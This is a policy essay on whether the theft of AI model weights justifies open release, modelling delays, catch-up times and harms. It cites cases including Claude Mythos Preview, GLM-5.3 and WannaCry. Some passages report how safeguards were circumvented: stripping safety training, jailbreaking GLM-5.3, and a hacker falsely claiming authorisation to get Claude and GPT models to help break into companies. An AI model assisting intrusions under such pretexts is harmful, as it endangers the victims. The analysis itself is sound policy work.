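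Anthropic once had a policy of roughly this kind. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set out the protections a model would need at each level of ability, including protection against theft. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had promised to pause development if it could not put the protections in place before reaching the next level. In the third version, Anthropic dropped that promise and made SL4 a recommendation for the whole industry, but it kept the protections it already had.

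The company's reasons illustrate the main difficulty with not building. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that some of the later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible for one company alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that one-sided commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A personal account by someone at the company, also titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The commitment to pause was therefore never quite as firm as many people supposed.

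In the example, not building scores 0 only if the rival state could not build an equivalent model itself. If there is a 20 per cent chance that it would, the expected score for not building falls to −6, which is worse than the −4 for publishing. A halt would need to bind nearly every capable developer, including those in the rival state. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that US companies notify the government before large training runs, and that runs breaking the rules be stopped. Without similar rules in China, binding American companies in this way could give China the lead.

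A developer learns what a model can do mostly by testing it after training, when the weights already exist and can be stolen. The developer can make a reasonable forecast beforehand from existing models of a similar size, but these forecasts are least reliable for the first model to gain a new and dangerous ability.

*Peter Jordan's Quick takes* suggests that theft might discourage people from building dangerous models. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would gain much from training one, so better security might speed up the race. This is possible in an extreme case, but companies have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on single models while their security was weak. A developer can still sell access to its model after a foreign intelligence service steals a copy.

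### Control what is harder to steal

In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei addresses the fear behind the theft premise, that an authoritarian state will gain the most powerful AI, though he does not argue from the theft of weights. His greatest worry is that such a state could use the AI to achieve permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He thinks this danger does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, since the most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security services. His second worry is that criminals or terrorists will use a powerful model for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the model's own aims will be seriously flawed.

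He supports three measures:

1. The United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and should stop smuggling.
2. It should act against distillation on an industrial scale, which by his account can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the best American models.
3. All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should undergo mandatory safety tests before release.

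The case for chip controls as an answer to theft is that chips are harder to take than weights. Once a spy has copied a weight file, duplicating it costs nothing, but smugglers have to obtain and move every chip, and a state needs a great many to train a leading model or run a stolen one widely. Controls can therefore limit the harm even after a theft.

Chip controls would limit the harm from a release in the same way. If a shortage of chips halved the harm the rival state could do in the example, from 30 units to 15, keeping the model closed with today's security would be worth 6.5 units and publishing it would be worth 11. The advantage of publishing would then grow from 3 units to 4.5. So someone who accepts the theft premise can consistently support both chip controls and open release.

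Amodei worries much more about what other downloaders might do. He thinks wide access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders, whereas that month's industry letter suggested it favors defenders. He writes that in biology, a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defense would take years even in the best case. He wants each model tested to settle such questions.

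All his measures have weaknesses, some of which he concedes. He calls chip smuggling "rampant", and says that testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require the Chinese government to take part. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, which threaten China too. But a state that had stolen a model, or secretly trained one for its army, would be unlikely to submit it for testing. Testing would therefore do little about his greatest worry, for which he relies mainly on chip controls. Resellers replaced every account Anthropic closed, which suggests that companies will struggle to stop distillation by themselves.

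The statement is also vague about what should happen when an open model fails a test, as *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out. Amodei praises open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", but the essay reports that the industry expects open models to be dangerously good at hacking within a year. If developers could not publish models that failed the test, Amodei's position would allow open weights in general but rule out many of the best open models. A closed model with the same abilities might pass because its developer can add filters and watch for misuse.

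Anthropic also has a commercial interest here, because it sells access to closed models and competes with the Chinese companies that chip controls would hold back. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused the company of using safety to defend its business. Amodei replies that he opposes a ban on Chinese models, even though it would have shielded Anthropic from competition. This is a fair reply about the ban, but the company still has a commercial interest in the measures he does support.

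### Judge each model by its marginal risk

Some of Zuckerberg's sharpest critics approved of the release he was defending. Mowshowitz writes of Llama 3.1, "I am fine with this release". He was more than 99 per cent sure that it was safe enough in practice, based on what people already knew about other models at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and he thought lawful users would benefit. His one reservation was that the release might help America's rivals build their own models, which he expected to be its largest effect, though not yet large. Heim also called the release beneficial, as did the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who warned that publishing a leading model would soon become irresponsible.

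They approved because the model could not do much harm. That reason would have held even if Meta's security had been perfect, and it would not apply to a much more dangerous model, however easy that model was to steal. RAND similarly says that whether a developer should publish a model depends on whether the model's risks justify controlling access. Theft is still one of several considerations in that decision.

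The case-by-case approach depends on good tests, and Mowshowitz did not think Meta's were good enough. Meta found that Llama 3.1 gave no significant help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. He objected that this result means little unless the testers first removed the model's safety training, as an attacker would. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, reported that his team could strip that training from a smaller Llama 3 model in minutes, for 50 cents. Mowshowitz still believed Llama 3.1 was safe, but for reasons that had little to do with Meta's tests, and he doubted that the same tests would catch a dangerous model.

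Someone must also be willing to refuse to release a model. Mowshowitz saw no strong connection between the evidence that Llama 3.1 was safe and Meta's decision to publish it, and he understood Zuckerberg to be promising to keep publishing models regardless of what the next one could do. Mowshowitz writes that he would have called the release good overall if Zuckerberg had endorsed a sensible limit for later models.

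*Open Questions On Open Weights* suggests waiting for experience to decide. It says open weights will probably prove unsustainable in the long run but would not spend political capital on banning them now. It argues that AI will make biological attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, and that governments will react strongly to the first small disaster. It admits that there may be no small disaster first, because such attacks are rare and AI is improving fast. Another problem with waiting is that a ban after the first disaster would stop new releases, but people would still have every model already published.

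### What each conclusion assumes besides theft

Each of these conclusions, like open release, needs a further assumption. People who want to secure the labs assume that better security can make theft much less likely without slowing research so much that the rival catches up anyway. Someone who is certain that rivals will steal the weights whatever the labs do can't consistently expect better security to work. Aschenbrenner can, because he believes that rivals will steal the weights only if security stays as it is.

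Refusing to build a dangerous model assumes that developers can recognise the danger before training and that no one else will build the same thing soon. Amodei's approach assumes that chips will remain scarce and necessary for China, and that governments can enforce the tests, including on foreign models. Judging each model separately assumes that tests can measure the added harm before publication and that a bad result would stop the release.

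The argument for open release makes assumptions about other downloaders, and it also assumes that none of these alternatives would work better. Zuckerberg's letter does consider one alternative, keeping weights closed, and his objection to it is strongest if secrecy fails almost immediately. If secrecy lasts even a year, the developer and its government have time to use the model before rivals do.

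## How much time withholding weights buys

A rival state can get a model's weights as soon as the developer publishes them. If the developer withholds them, the rival has to steal them, which it might manage the next day, months later or never. The claim that rivals will steal the weights anyway is about whether they get them, but the harm from publishing also depends on how much sooner they get them.

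Even if nobody steals a closed model's weights, another developer will eventually publish a model about as good, and withholding the weights then protects very little. The time between the closed model's completion and that publication is the catch-up time. Withholding the weights can keep the model's abilities from a rival for at most that long, and for less time if the rival steals the weights.

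### The average delay

Call the catch-up time T, and suppose that theft is equally likely in every month, at a rate r. The chance that the rival still lacks the weights after t months is then e^(−rt), the same formula that describes how much of a radioactive sample is left. Adding up that chance from the first day to month T gives the average number of months the rival goes without:

months denied = (1 − e^(−rT)) / r

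If the catch-up time is six months and the chance of theft within that period is 50 per cent, r is about 0.12 and withholding the weights delays the rival by 4.3 months on average. At 90 per cent, r is 0.38 and the average delay is 2.3 months. At 99 per cent, the average delay is still 1.3 months, because even a very likely theft rarely happens immediately.

These figures illustrate the formula and are not estimates of the real risk. The next table varies the catch-up time but keeps the same three theft rates.

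| Catch-up time | Months denied with no theft | If theft is 50% likely within six months | If 90% likely | If 99% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 3 months | 3 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 6 months | 6 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 12 months | 12 | 6.5 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

When theft is quick, a longer catch-up time adds little to the delay. The average delay can never exceed 1/r, which is 2.6 months in the 90 per cent column.

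The estimated delay depends heavily on the assumption that theft happens at a steady rate. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that spies are already inside the company and copy each model the day it is finished, and a 10 per cent chance that they never get in. Theft within six months is still 90 per cent likely, but the average delay falls from 2.3 months to 0.6. Andreessen's description of fully penetrated labs is close to this case. But if a state first has to recruit an employee, and is certain to succeed but only in the fifth month, withholding delays it by nearly five months. So even someone who is sure that a rival will steal the weights has to estimate when, in order to judge how much time withholding buys.

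### When release comes out ahead

The formula given earlier for the value of a release treated theft as all or nothing. A better version counts the months. Let b be the monthly benefit to benign users of having the weights, beyond what they already get by paying for the closed service. Let s be the monthly harm the rival state does with the model, and n the monthly harm done by non-state actors (criminals, terrorist groups and lone individuals). Publishing at once, instead of waiting for others to catch up, is worthwhile if

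bT > s × (1 − e^(−rT)) / r + nT

In the earlier example, release had a benefit of 10 units, a harm of 4 from other downloaders and a harm of 30 from the rival, and it broke even when theft was 80 per cent likely. If these are monthly amounts and the catch-up time is six months, release breaks even only when theft within that time is 99.3 per cent likely. The threshold is higher because the earlier formula treated a theft in the fourth month as if the rival had had the model from the start. Release now does no net harm only if the rival would otherwise steal the weights within a little over five weeks, on average.

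| Catch-up time | Value of publishing at once, with no theft | If theft is 50% likely within six months | If 90% likely | If 99% likely | If theft is certain and instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | −24 | −22 | −19 | −15 | +6 |
| 3 months | −72 | −58 | −35 | −17 | +18 |
| 6 months | −144 | −94 | −34 | −3 | +36 |
| 12 months | −288 | −123 | −5 | +33 | +72 |

The last column is the best case for Zuckerberg's argument, because theft is certain and instant. The rival then does the same harm whether or not the weights are published, but publishing still adds the harm from everyone else. Publishing is the better choice here only because b is larger than n.

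When the catch-up time is close to zero, keeping a model closed protects almost nothing, whatever the risk of theft, because another developer will soon publish an equally good one. Publishing it at once also gains almost nothing, at least for the users counted here. R Street's argument that others will soon match a restricted model therefore works without any theft. It is also much easier to check than the premise that rival states will steal the weights.

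A long catch-up time strengthens the case for secrecy if nobody steals the weights, but it strengthens the case for release if a rival steals them quickly. Benign users would then wait a year for something that the rival had after a few weeks.

The monthly amounts are unlikely to stay constant. A model that finds security flaws is probably most dangerous when it is new, before anyone has fixed the flaws it can find. The first months of delay would then be worth more than later ones, and the table would understate the value of secrecy. The comparison also leaves out whatever the rival builds during its extra months with the model, and the benefits of that work could outlast the catch-up time.

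### How long others take to catch up

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures how far open models trail closed ones by combining results from many tests into a single score for each model. It put the average lag at three months in October 2025. In May 2026 it found that the lag since January had averaged four months, about the same difference in ability as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The individual scores are quite uncertain. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 152 with a plausible range of 148 to 159, while GPT-5.5 scored 158 with a range of 155 to 166.

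The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests open models on its own servers, and tests American closed models with their outer safeguards switched off so that refusals don't hide what they can do. It then estimates the difficulty of the tasks and the ability of the models together. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this model, published in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In hacking, it matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. An earlier CAISI evaluation had put another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind.

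In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers only hacking. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones that would suit a data analyst with little security knowledge to ones that call for ten or more years of experience. GLM-5.2 did as well on these as the best models released four months earlier. AISI also tested models in a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI trusts this second result less because it has fewer such networks than short tasks. In 2025 it had measured lags of six to ten months, so the gap in hacking had narrowed.

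These figures differ partly because they compare different abilities. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, warns that a single number for the gap hides which skills the models have. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent on one set of school mathematics problems and Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model, scored 99.5. On a private test of rewriting programs in another computer language, they scored 42 and 80. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or not, but not on questions they have never seen. Z.ai had rated its model's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, whereas CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on the private test. Older estimates varied even more. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Epoch AI that open models lagged by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

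A catch-up time of four to eight months is a reasonable assumption for late 2026. The true figure is probably somewhat longer, because the evaluators count from the day a closed model goes on sale. A thief can take the weights as soon as training ends, and the developer may test the model for weeks or months before selling it.

The wait may be shorter for China than for everyone else, however. Chinese companies publish most of the best open models, and the Chinese state could in principle use such a model as soon as the company has trained it. Mark Witzke, who researches technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that China may come to find such models "too dangerous to be released, especially in open form". If Beijing then restricted publication, benign users elsewhere would wait much longer for open weights while China had its own. In that case, an American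 release would do less harm relative to its benefits, even if nobody had stolen anything.

### The record of weight theft

The rate of theft is much harder to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, and no case involving a leading closed model seems to have become public in the following year.

In March 2023 someone leaked the weights of Meta's first Llama model on the forum 4chan, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. Neither model was among the most capable of its time, and nobody has shown that a state was involved in either leak.

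Other AI secrets have also been stolen. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, began copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data-centre software in 2022, while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. A US jury convicted him of economic espionage in January 2026. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI discussion forum and took details of the company's technology, but apparently did not reach the systems that held its models.

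Google discovered Ding's copying about a year and a half after it began, and the public learned of the OpenAI break-in from the *New York Times* in July 2024, more than a year after it happened. If other thefts take as long to come to light, one from late 2025 or 2026 could easily still be secret.

The absence of publicly known thefts proves little about how often weights are stolen, as a rough calculation shows. About 45 months passed between the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 and December 2026. If every theft became public at once, 45 months without one would make a rate above 0.07 a month unlikely, by the usual 95 per cent standard. That is a 33 per cent chance of theft within six months, far too low to justify publishing in the example above. But if only one theft in ten became public, the same record would be compatible with a rate of up to 0.67 a month, or a 98 per cent chance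 within six months. The public record can't distinguish between these cases, so it neither supports nor refutes Zuckerberg's premise.

### What the months were worth for Mythos Preview

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview is the best available test of what a few months can achieve. The company announced it on 7 April 2026 as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (programs that use a flaw to break into a system) entirely by itself. Anthropic expected others to match this ability soon, so the whole purpose of Project Glasswing was to give the people who repair important software a head start.

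At first, open models remained far behind. The ExploitBench test gives a model 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and scores how powerful an attack it can build from each. In CAISI's testing, Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent and GLM-5.2, published ten weeks later, scored 21 per cent. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported 32 per cent for Kimi K3. Kimi never ran its own code on the target, which is the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi did complete AISI's simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, though no defenders were watching that network.

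The gap then closed quickly. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, measured its ExploitBench score at 54 per cent. Z.ai ran this test itself, but the difference from Mythos Preview's 57 per cent is small, because the official evaluators' figures for GLM-5.2 varied by about three points between two assessments. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further, mostly on programming and security tasks, rather than starting from scratch. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, says the hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". AISI had warned in July that its measured lag did not predict whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump. An average lag is therefore a poor guide to when a particular dangerous ability will spread.

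Z.ai planned to publish the weights two weeks after the announcement, which gives a head start of a little under five months. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic analysis by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), says that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress the danger of a free competitor. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who has no such reason and generally supports open models, agrees that GLM-5.3 crossed the threshold.

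Epoch AI's measurement is less clear. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 launched in August, so the comparison is with models from January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On that reading, GLM-5.3 was still somewhat weaker overall than Mythos Preview, perhaps because it was better at building exploits than at other parts of hacking. The head start would then have been longer than five months.

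During those months, Fasano and colleagues report, the defenders in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, which is over 2,000 a month even spread over the full five months. But that figure includes every flaw found, whether or not it has been repaired. For each one, someone has to write a repair and users have to install it.

Publishing a repair can itself be dangerous, because an attacker can study it to learn where the flaw is. Mozilla publishes repairs to its Firefox browser before they reach ordinary users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A victim only had to click a link. For such flaws, the head start helps only if users install the repair before attackers get a capable model, so defenders who find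 a flaw in the fifth month may be too late.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, gives the main argument that the delay was worth little. He wrote that Mythos Preview's weights could have been open in April and the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more break-ins, but thought they would speed up an existing trend rather than cause a catastrophe. His evidence was that little had visibly changed in the month or more since Z.ai published GLM-5.3.

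That evidence dates from September, when defenders had already had Mythos Preview for nearly five months. Attackers using GLM-5.3 were looking for flaws in software that Glasswing's members had been searching since April. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, both groups would have started on the same day, and attackers, unlike defenders, don't have to wait for anyone to install an update. The calm in September could therefore mean either that the delay was useless or that it worked.

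It also lasted only until October, when people working in security announced so many critical flaws, including one in the web programming language PHP, that the month became known as "Black October". Lambert then conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word, though he largely stood by his view. Most of the announcements were of flaws, not break-ins, and announcing a flaw often means that defenders found it first. Still, the number of flaws suggests that five months was too short to find the worst ones in common software, let alone fix them.

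Even if a foreign state did steal Mythos Preview in May, Project Glasswing would still have been useful, because every repair removes a vulnerability the state could have exploited, and criminals would still have had to wait for GLM-5.3.

Meanwhile the best closed models kept improving, and each new ability started a new catch-up period for defenders. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a simulated network with stronger security than the earlier one and no planted route in. OpenAI's two newest models broke into it in every completed run, while its older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Defenders who had caught up with Mythos Preview's discoveries by then faced a new set, and had perhaps another few months before open models could make the same discoveries.

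### Delayed release

If the months are valuable but can't last, a developer can keep the weights closed for a while and then publish them. The formula indicates how long. After t months, the chance that the rival still lacks the weights is e^(−rt). One more month of secrecy is worthwhile as long as the harm it prevents is larger than the benefit it withholds:

s × e^(−rt) + n > b

With the monthly amounts used above, withholding the weights is better than publishing them until the chance that the rival still lacks them falls to 20 per cent. If theft is 50 per cent likely within six months, that takes about 14 months, so the developer should withhold the weights for the full six months until others catch up. If theft is 90 per cent likely, it should publish after about four months, and if theft is 99 per cent likely, after about two. In the 99 per cent case, a two-month delay is worth 19 units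 more than publishing at once, while withholding for all six months is worth only 3 more. A high risk of theft is therefore usually a better argument for a short delay than for immediate release. Publishing at once is best only when theft is practically instant. If non-state actors do more harm than benign users gain, publishing before others do is never the better choice in this calculation.

Announcing a release date might also change the rival's behaviour. A spy agency that can download the weights in two months has less reason to risk an agent inside the company, although it may decide that getting them earlier is worth the risk.

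In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that governments and companies should use such a period to prepare. Like Zuckerberg, she thinks that trying to keep an AI ability from spreading will fail in the long run, because once one developer has reached it, reaching it again becomes steadily cheaper. But this takes time, and she calls the interval between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Her argument requires only that the interval be long enough for useful work. Whether spies shorten it for one state matters less, because the same preparations help against that state too.

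Others who start from quite different positions also value this interval. AISI calls it "preparation time" for defenders. Lambert's April 2026 Interconnects essay *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, which opposes restrictions on open models, calls a delay of 6 to 18 months before open models catch up "a total blessing". *Open Questions On Open Weights* applies the idea to AI systems that might turn against people. If the closed models are trustworthy, their lead of about six months gives them time to warn of dangerous open ones and help plan a response. The delay these writers welcome exists only because open developers are behind, and it doesn't guarantee that the leading developer will wait before publishing.

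Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability and used the time for tests with selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) that this was, to their knowledge, the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying an open release.

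The precedent is encouraging, but two weeks is very little time. Project Glasswing had months and did not finish. Z.ai also said that it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring protect only Z.ai's own service. The refusal training remains in the released weights, but Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. A delay this short can let a few partners look for the worst flaws, but it can't make the model itself safe to publish.

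A developer could instead wait until it meets a condition. Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model only once there is credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks. For a model like Mythos Preview, the condition might be that most users of the main browsers and operating systems have installed fixes for the flaws it found. A condition works better than a fixed date in one respect, because nobody knows in advance how long the fixes will take. But a developer that profits from keeping a model closed could keep citing new flaws as a reason to wait. A fixed date is harder to evade, and it presses software makers who might otherwise delay their fixes. A fixed date that an outside body could extend once would have some of the advantages of both.

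The main objection to any delay is that defenders need the weights too. In April, Lambert asked whether organisations could adapt an open model close to Mythos Preview to strengthen their own software. He thought it untenable for the world to rely on one private company to judge the security of essential systems. Open models are also cheaper to run. In AISI's simulated network attack, a full attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and little more than $1 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Lower costs would help small organisations that want to test their systems every week, but they would also help criminals.

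Hugging Face staff used GLM-5.2 during the July break-in. Clem Delangue, the company's head, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

Papadatos is right about hospitals, but most hospitals wouldn't search their software for flaws even if they had the weights. They depend on the companies and volunteers who write the software, whose fixes protect every hospital that installs them. Relatively few people maintain the most widely used programs, so an AI developer can give them early access to a model without publishing its weights. The objection is more serious for organisations with their own unusual systems, such as a power company running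 decades-old control software that nobody outside the company maintains. Such a company needs a capable model itself, and it may not be allowed to send details of those systems to an AI developer's servers.

The developer could lend the weights to vetted defenders of this kind during the delay. But each defender would then hold another copy that a spy could steal, probably with weaker security than the developer's. The first Llama model leaked about a week after Meta began sharing it in a similar way. Giving defenders access through the developer's service avoids that risk, but the service's safeguards may refuse defensive work, as Claude's did at Hugging Face.

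## Who gains access when weights are published instead of stolen

Publishing a model's weights gives them to every government and to everyone else, rather than only to the government that would have stolen them. Lennart Heim made this point in a reply to Zuckerberg, quoted in *Llama Llama-3-405B?*. He wrote that thieves hide stolen technology so that they can exploit it in secret and "keep a backdoor open", whereas a public release spreads it around the world. He then asked about "threat actors other than states".

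The earlier calculations used an invented figure of 4 units for the harm from non-state actors. The actual harm depends on whether a thief would keep the model to itself and on what criminals and terrorists can do with weights that anyone can download.

### Why a thief would keep quiet

A state that steals a model has good reasons to keep the theft secret. An accusation would damage its relations with the victim's government, and the company would try to find and fix the security flaw that let the thief in. Continued access to an AI developer is unusually valuable because the stolen model will be out of date within months and the thief will want the next one. Banerjee suggests in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that labs might tighten security so much after a theft that the thief gets only "one chance", but also thinks there could be many chances because security is hard.

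A state that published a model it had stolen would also lose its advantage over other countries. If Russia stole a model that was good at finding flaws in software and then published it, Ukraine could download it the same day.

A developer could easily recognise a stolen copy of its model. Banerjee describes a developer training a model to react in a particular way to a secret passphrase. The developer can then type it into any suspicious model that appears online, including one that the thief offers only as a paid service. Such a service would earn little, since a state without huge data centres could not match the developer's prices.

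A stolen model could still spread in other ways. Banerjee mentions a sale to another state, perhaps for more than $100 million, though open models only a few months behind would lower the price. Hackers who believe in open software might steal a model to publish it. The thief's security could also fail, and the risk grows with wider use. A spy agency that keeps the weights on one isolated system can guard them well but can't do much with them. If it wants the army, the police and favoured companies to use the model, it has to either run a large service or hand out copies.

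### When stolen secrets leak again

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers said it had hacking tools belonging to the US National Security Agency (NSA) and offered them at auction. Nobody has publicly established who the group was. On 14 April 2017 it published a large set of the tools for free. One of them, EternalBlue, used a flaw in Windows to break into other computers on a network.

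Four weeks later, WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread by itself between computers, encrypting files and demanding a ransom. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted around a third of the hospital trusts in England. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that Buckeye, a hacking group widely linked to China, had been using versions of NSA tools since March 2016, 13 months before the Shadow Brokers published their copies. The company thought Buckeye might have rebuilt the tools after watching an NSA attack. Symantec found only a small number of targets, in Belgium, Luxembourg, Hong Kong, Vietnam and the Philippines.

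This is about the closest historical test of Heim's distinction. While one foreign group held the tools secretly, it used them to spy on a few organisations. Within a month of publication, attacks using similar tools had shut down hospitals. The comparison isn't perfect, because Buckeye did not have EternalBlue itself, and a group that wants to spy has no use for ransomware, which alerts its victims. But that difference in aims is part of Heim's point, since publication gives a tool to people with other aims.

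The American and British governments blamed WannaCry on North Korea, so the worst known misuse of the published tools was by a state. Advocates of open release usually have China in mind when they talk about theft. Even if China can steal any model, North Korea and Iran may not be able to, and publication would give them the weights without their having to steal them.

The case also supports Zuckerberg in one respect. The NSA is much better at keeping secrets than any AI company, yet someone obtained its tools and chose to publish them on the open internet rather than use them quietly. A state that had stolen a model might also publish it if the state had since built a better one and wanted to hurt the American company still selling the old one.

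Meta shared the first Llama model only with approved researchers, but it was leaked on 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, with little effect. Within a week or so, a programmer had published software that could run the smallest version on a laptop. In *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the leak the "100% inevitable result" of how Meta released the model. Meta had given the same file to many people, most of whom had little to lose if it got out.

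A spy agency would choose who receives a stolen model more carefully than Meta chose who received Llama, so the Llama leak is weak evidence of how long a state could keep a stolen model secret. It is better evidence of what happens to a model that many companies or ministries share. No serious harm from the leak has come to light, but the model was weak by today's standards.

In Zuckerberg's scenario, adversaries have the leading models while startups go without. Mowshowitz finds it curious that the stolen models spread no further. To prevent that spread, the rival state would have to guard the weights better than the company it stole them from. If it does, publishing the weights adds all the harm that non-state actors can do with them, because those actors would not otherwise have had them.

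The assumption that the thief keeps the weights secret makes a large difference to the earlier example. Suppose that theft is still 90 per cent likely, that the rival would do 30 units of harm and that benign users would gain 10 from a release, but that other downloaders would do 12 units of harm instead of 4. If the thief keeps the weights secret, publishing them is worth 10 − 12 − 3 = −5. If there is an even chance that a stolen copy reaches the public, criminals would get the model 45 per cent of the time without a release, so publishing would add only 6.6 units of harm from them. Assuming that hospitals and businesses would not use stolen weights, publishing is then worth 10 − 6.6 − 3 = 0.4. An advocate of open release would therefore have a stronger case if they also argued that stolen weights are likely to leak to the public.

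### What criminals do with open weights

Criminals have shown a lot of interest in open models. In May 2026, someone leaked nearly six months of internal chats from The Gentlemen, a ransomware gang that encrypts victims' files and demands payment. The gang had claimed 328 victims since January, about a tenth of the worldwide total. KELA's *Inside The Gentlemen Leak* (2026) describes members discussing the Chinese models Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi for programming. One member shared a version of Qwen without its safeguards, and another suggested renting chips and using Qwen to sort through hundreds of gigabytes of stolen files.

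Open weights suit that last task well, since a gang would be foolish to send stolen files to an American AI company. But the chats contain only a suggestion, with no evidence that anyone carried it out. *GOLD SHERWOOD*, Sophos' profile of the same gang, finds only that the gang's partners may have used AI, particularly DeepSeek, and that it is unclear exactly how.

The chats also show how quickly criminals use whatever becomes public. The Gentlemen had studied the leaked chats of an older gang, Black Basta, to improve their own fraudulent emails.

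Modified open models are easy to find. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models with deliberately removed safeguards, published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. Other users had repackaged each one 2.4 times on average, mostly into smaller files, and three accounts made more than half of these copies. Chinese models were the basis for 38 per cent of the collections. The report also found 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that used such models, and classified a quarter of them, about 400, as explicitly malicious. Nobody knows how many of those programs have hurt anyone, and people also want unrestricted models for fiction, pornography and legitimate security work.

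The best-documented attacks of 2026 used models that ran on someone else's computers. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a low-skilled hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He told the models he had permission to test the companies' security, and he often gave only vague instructions and let the model work out the rest. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine.

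In October, The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) described a larger operation that targeted an estimated 62 organisations, run by partners of The Gentlemen and another gang, INC. A human approved each step, and commercial models carried it out through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI models. When a model refused, the operator usually reworded the request instead of looking for a less restrictive model.

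These cases weaken the argument for keeping weights secret. If criminals can get a closed model to help them, publishing its weights adds less harm than it would if its safeguards worked. Uren thinks the hacker could have done the same by June with Qwen 3.6 on his own computer. However, the developer of a closed model can still respond once it learns of such a case.

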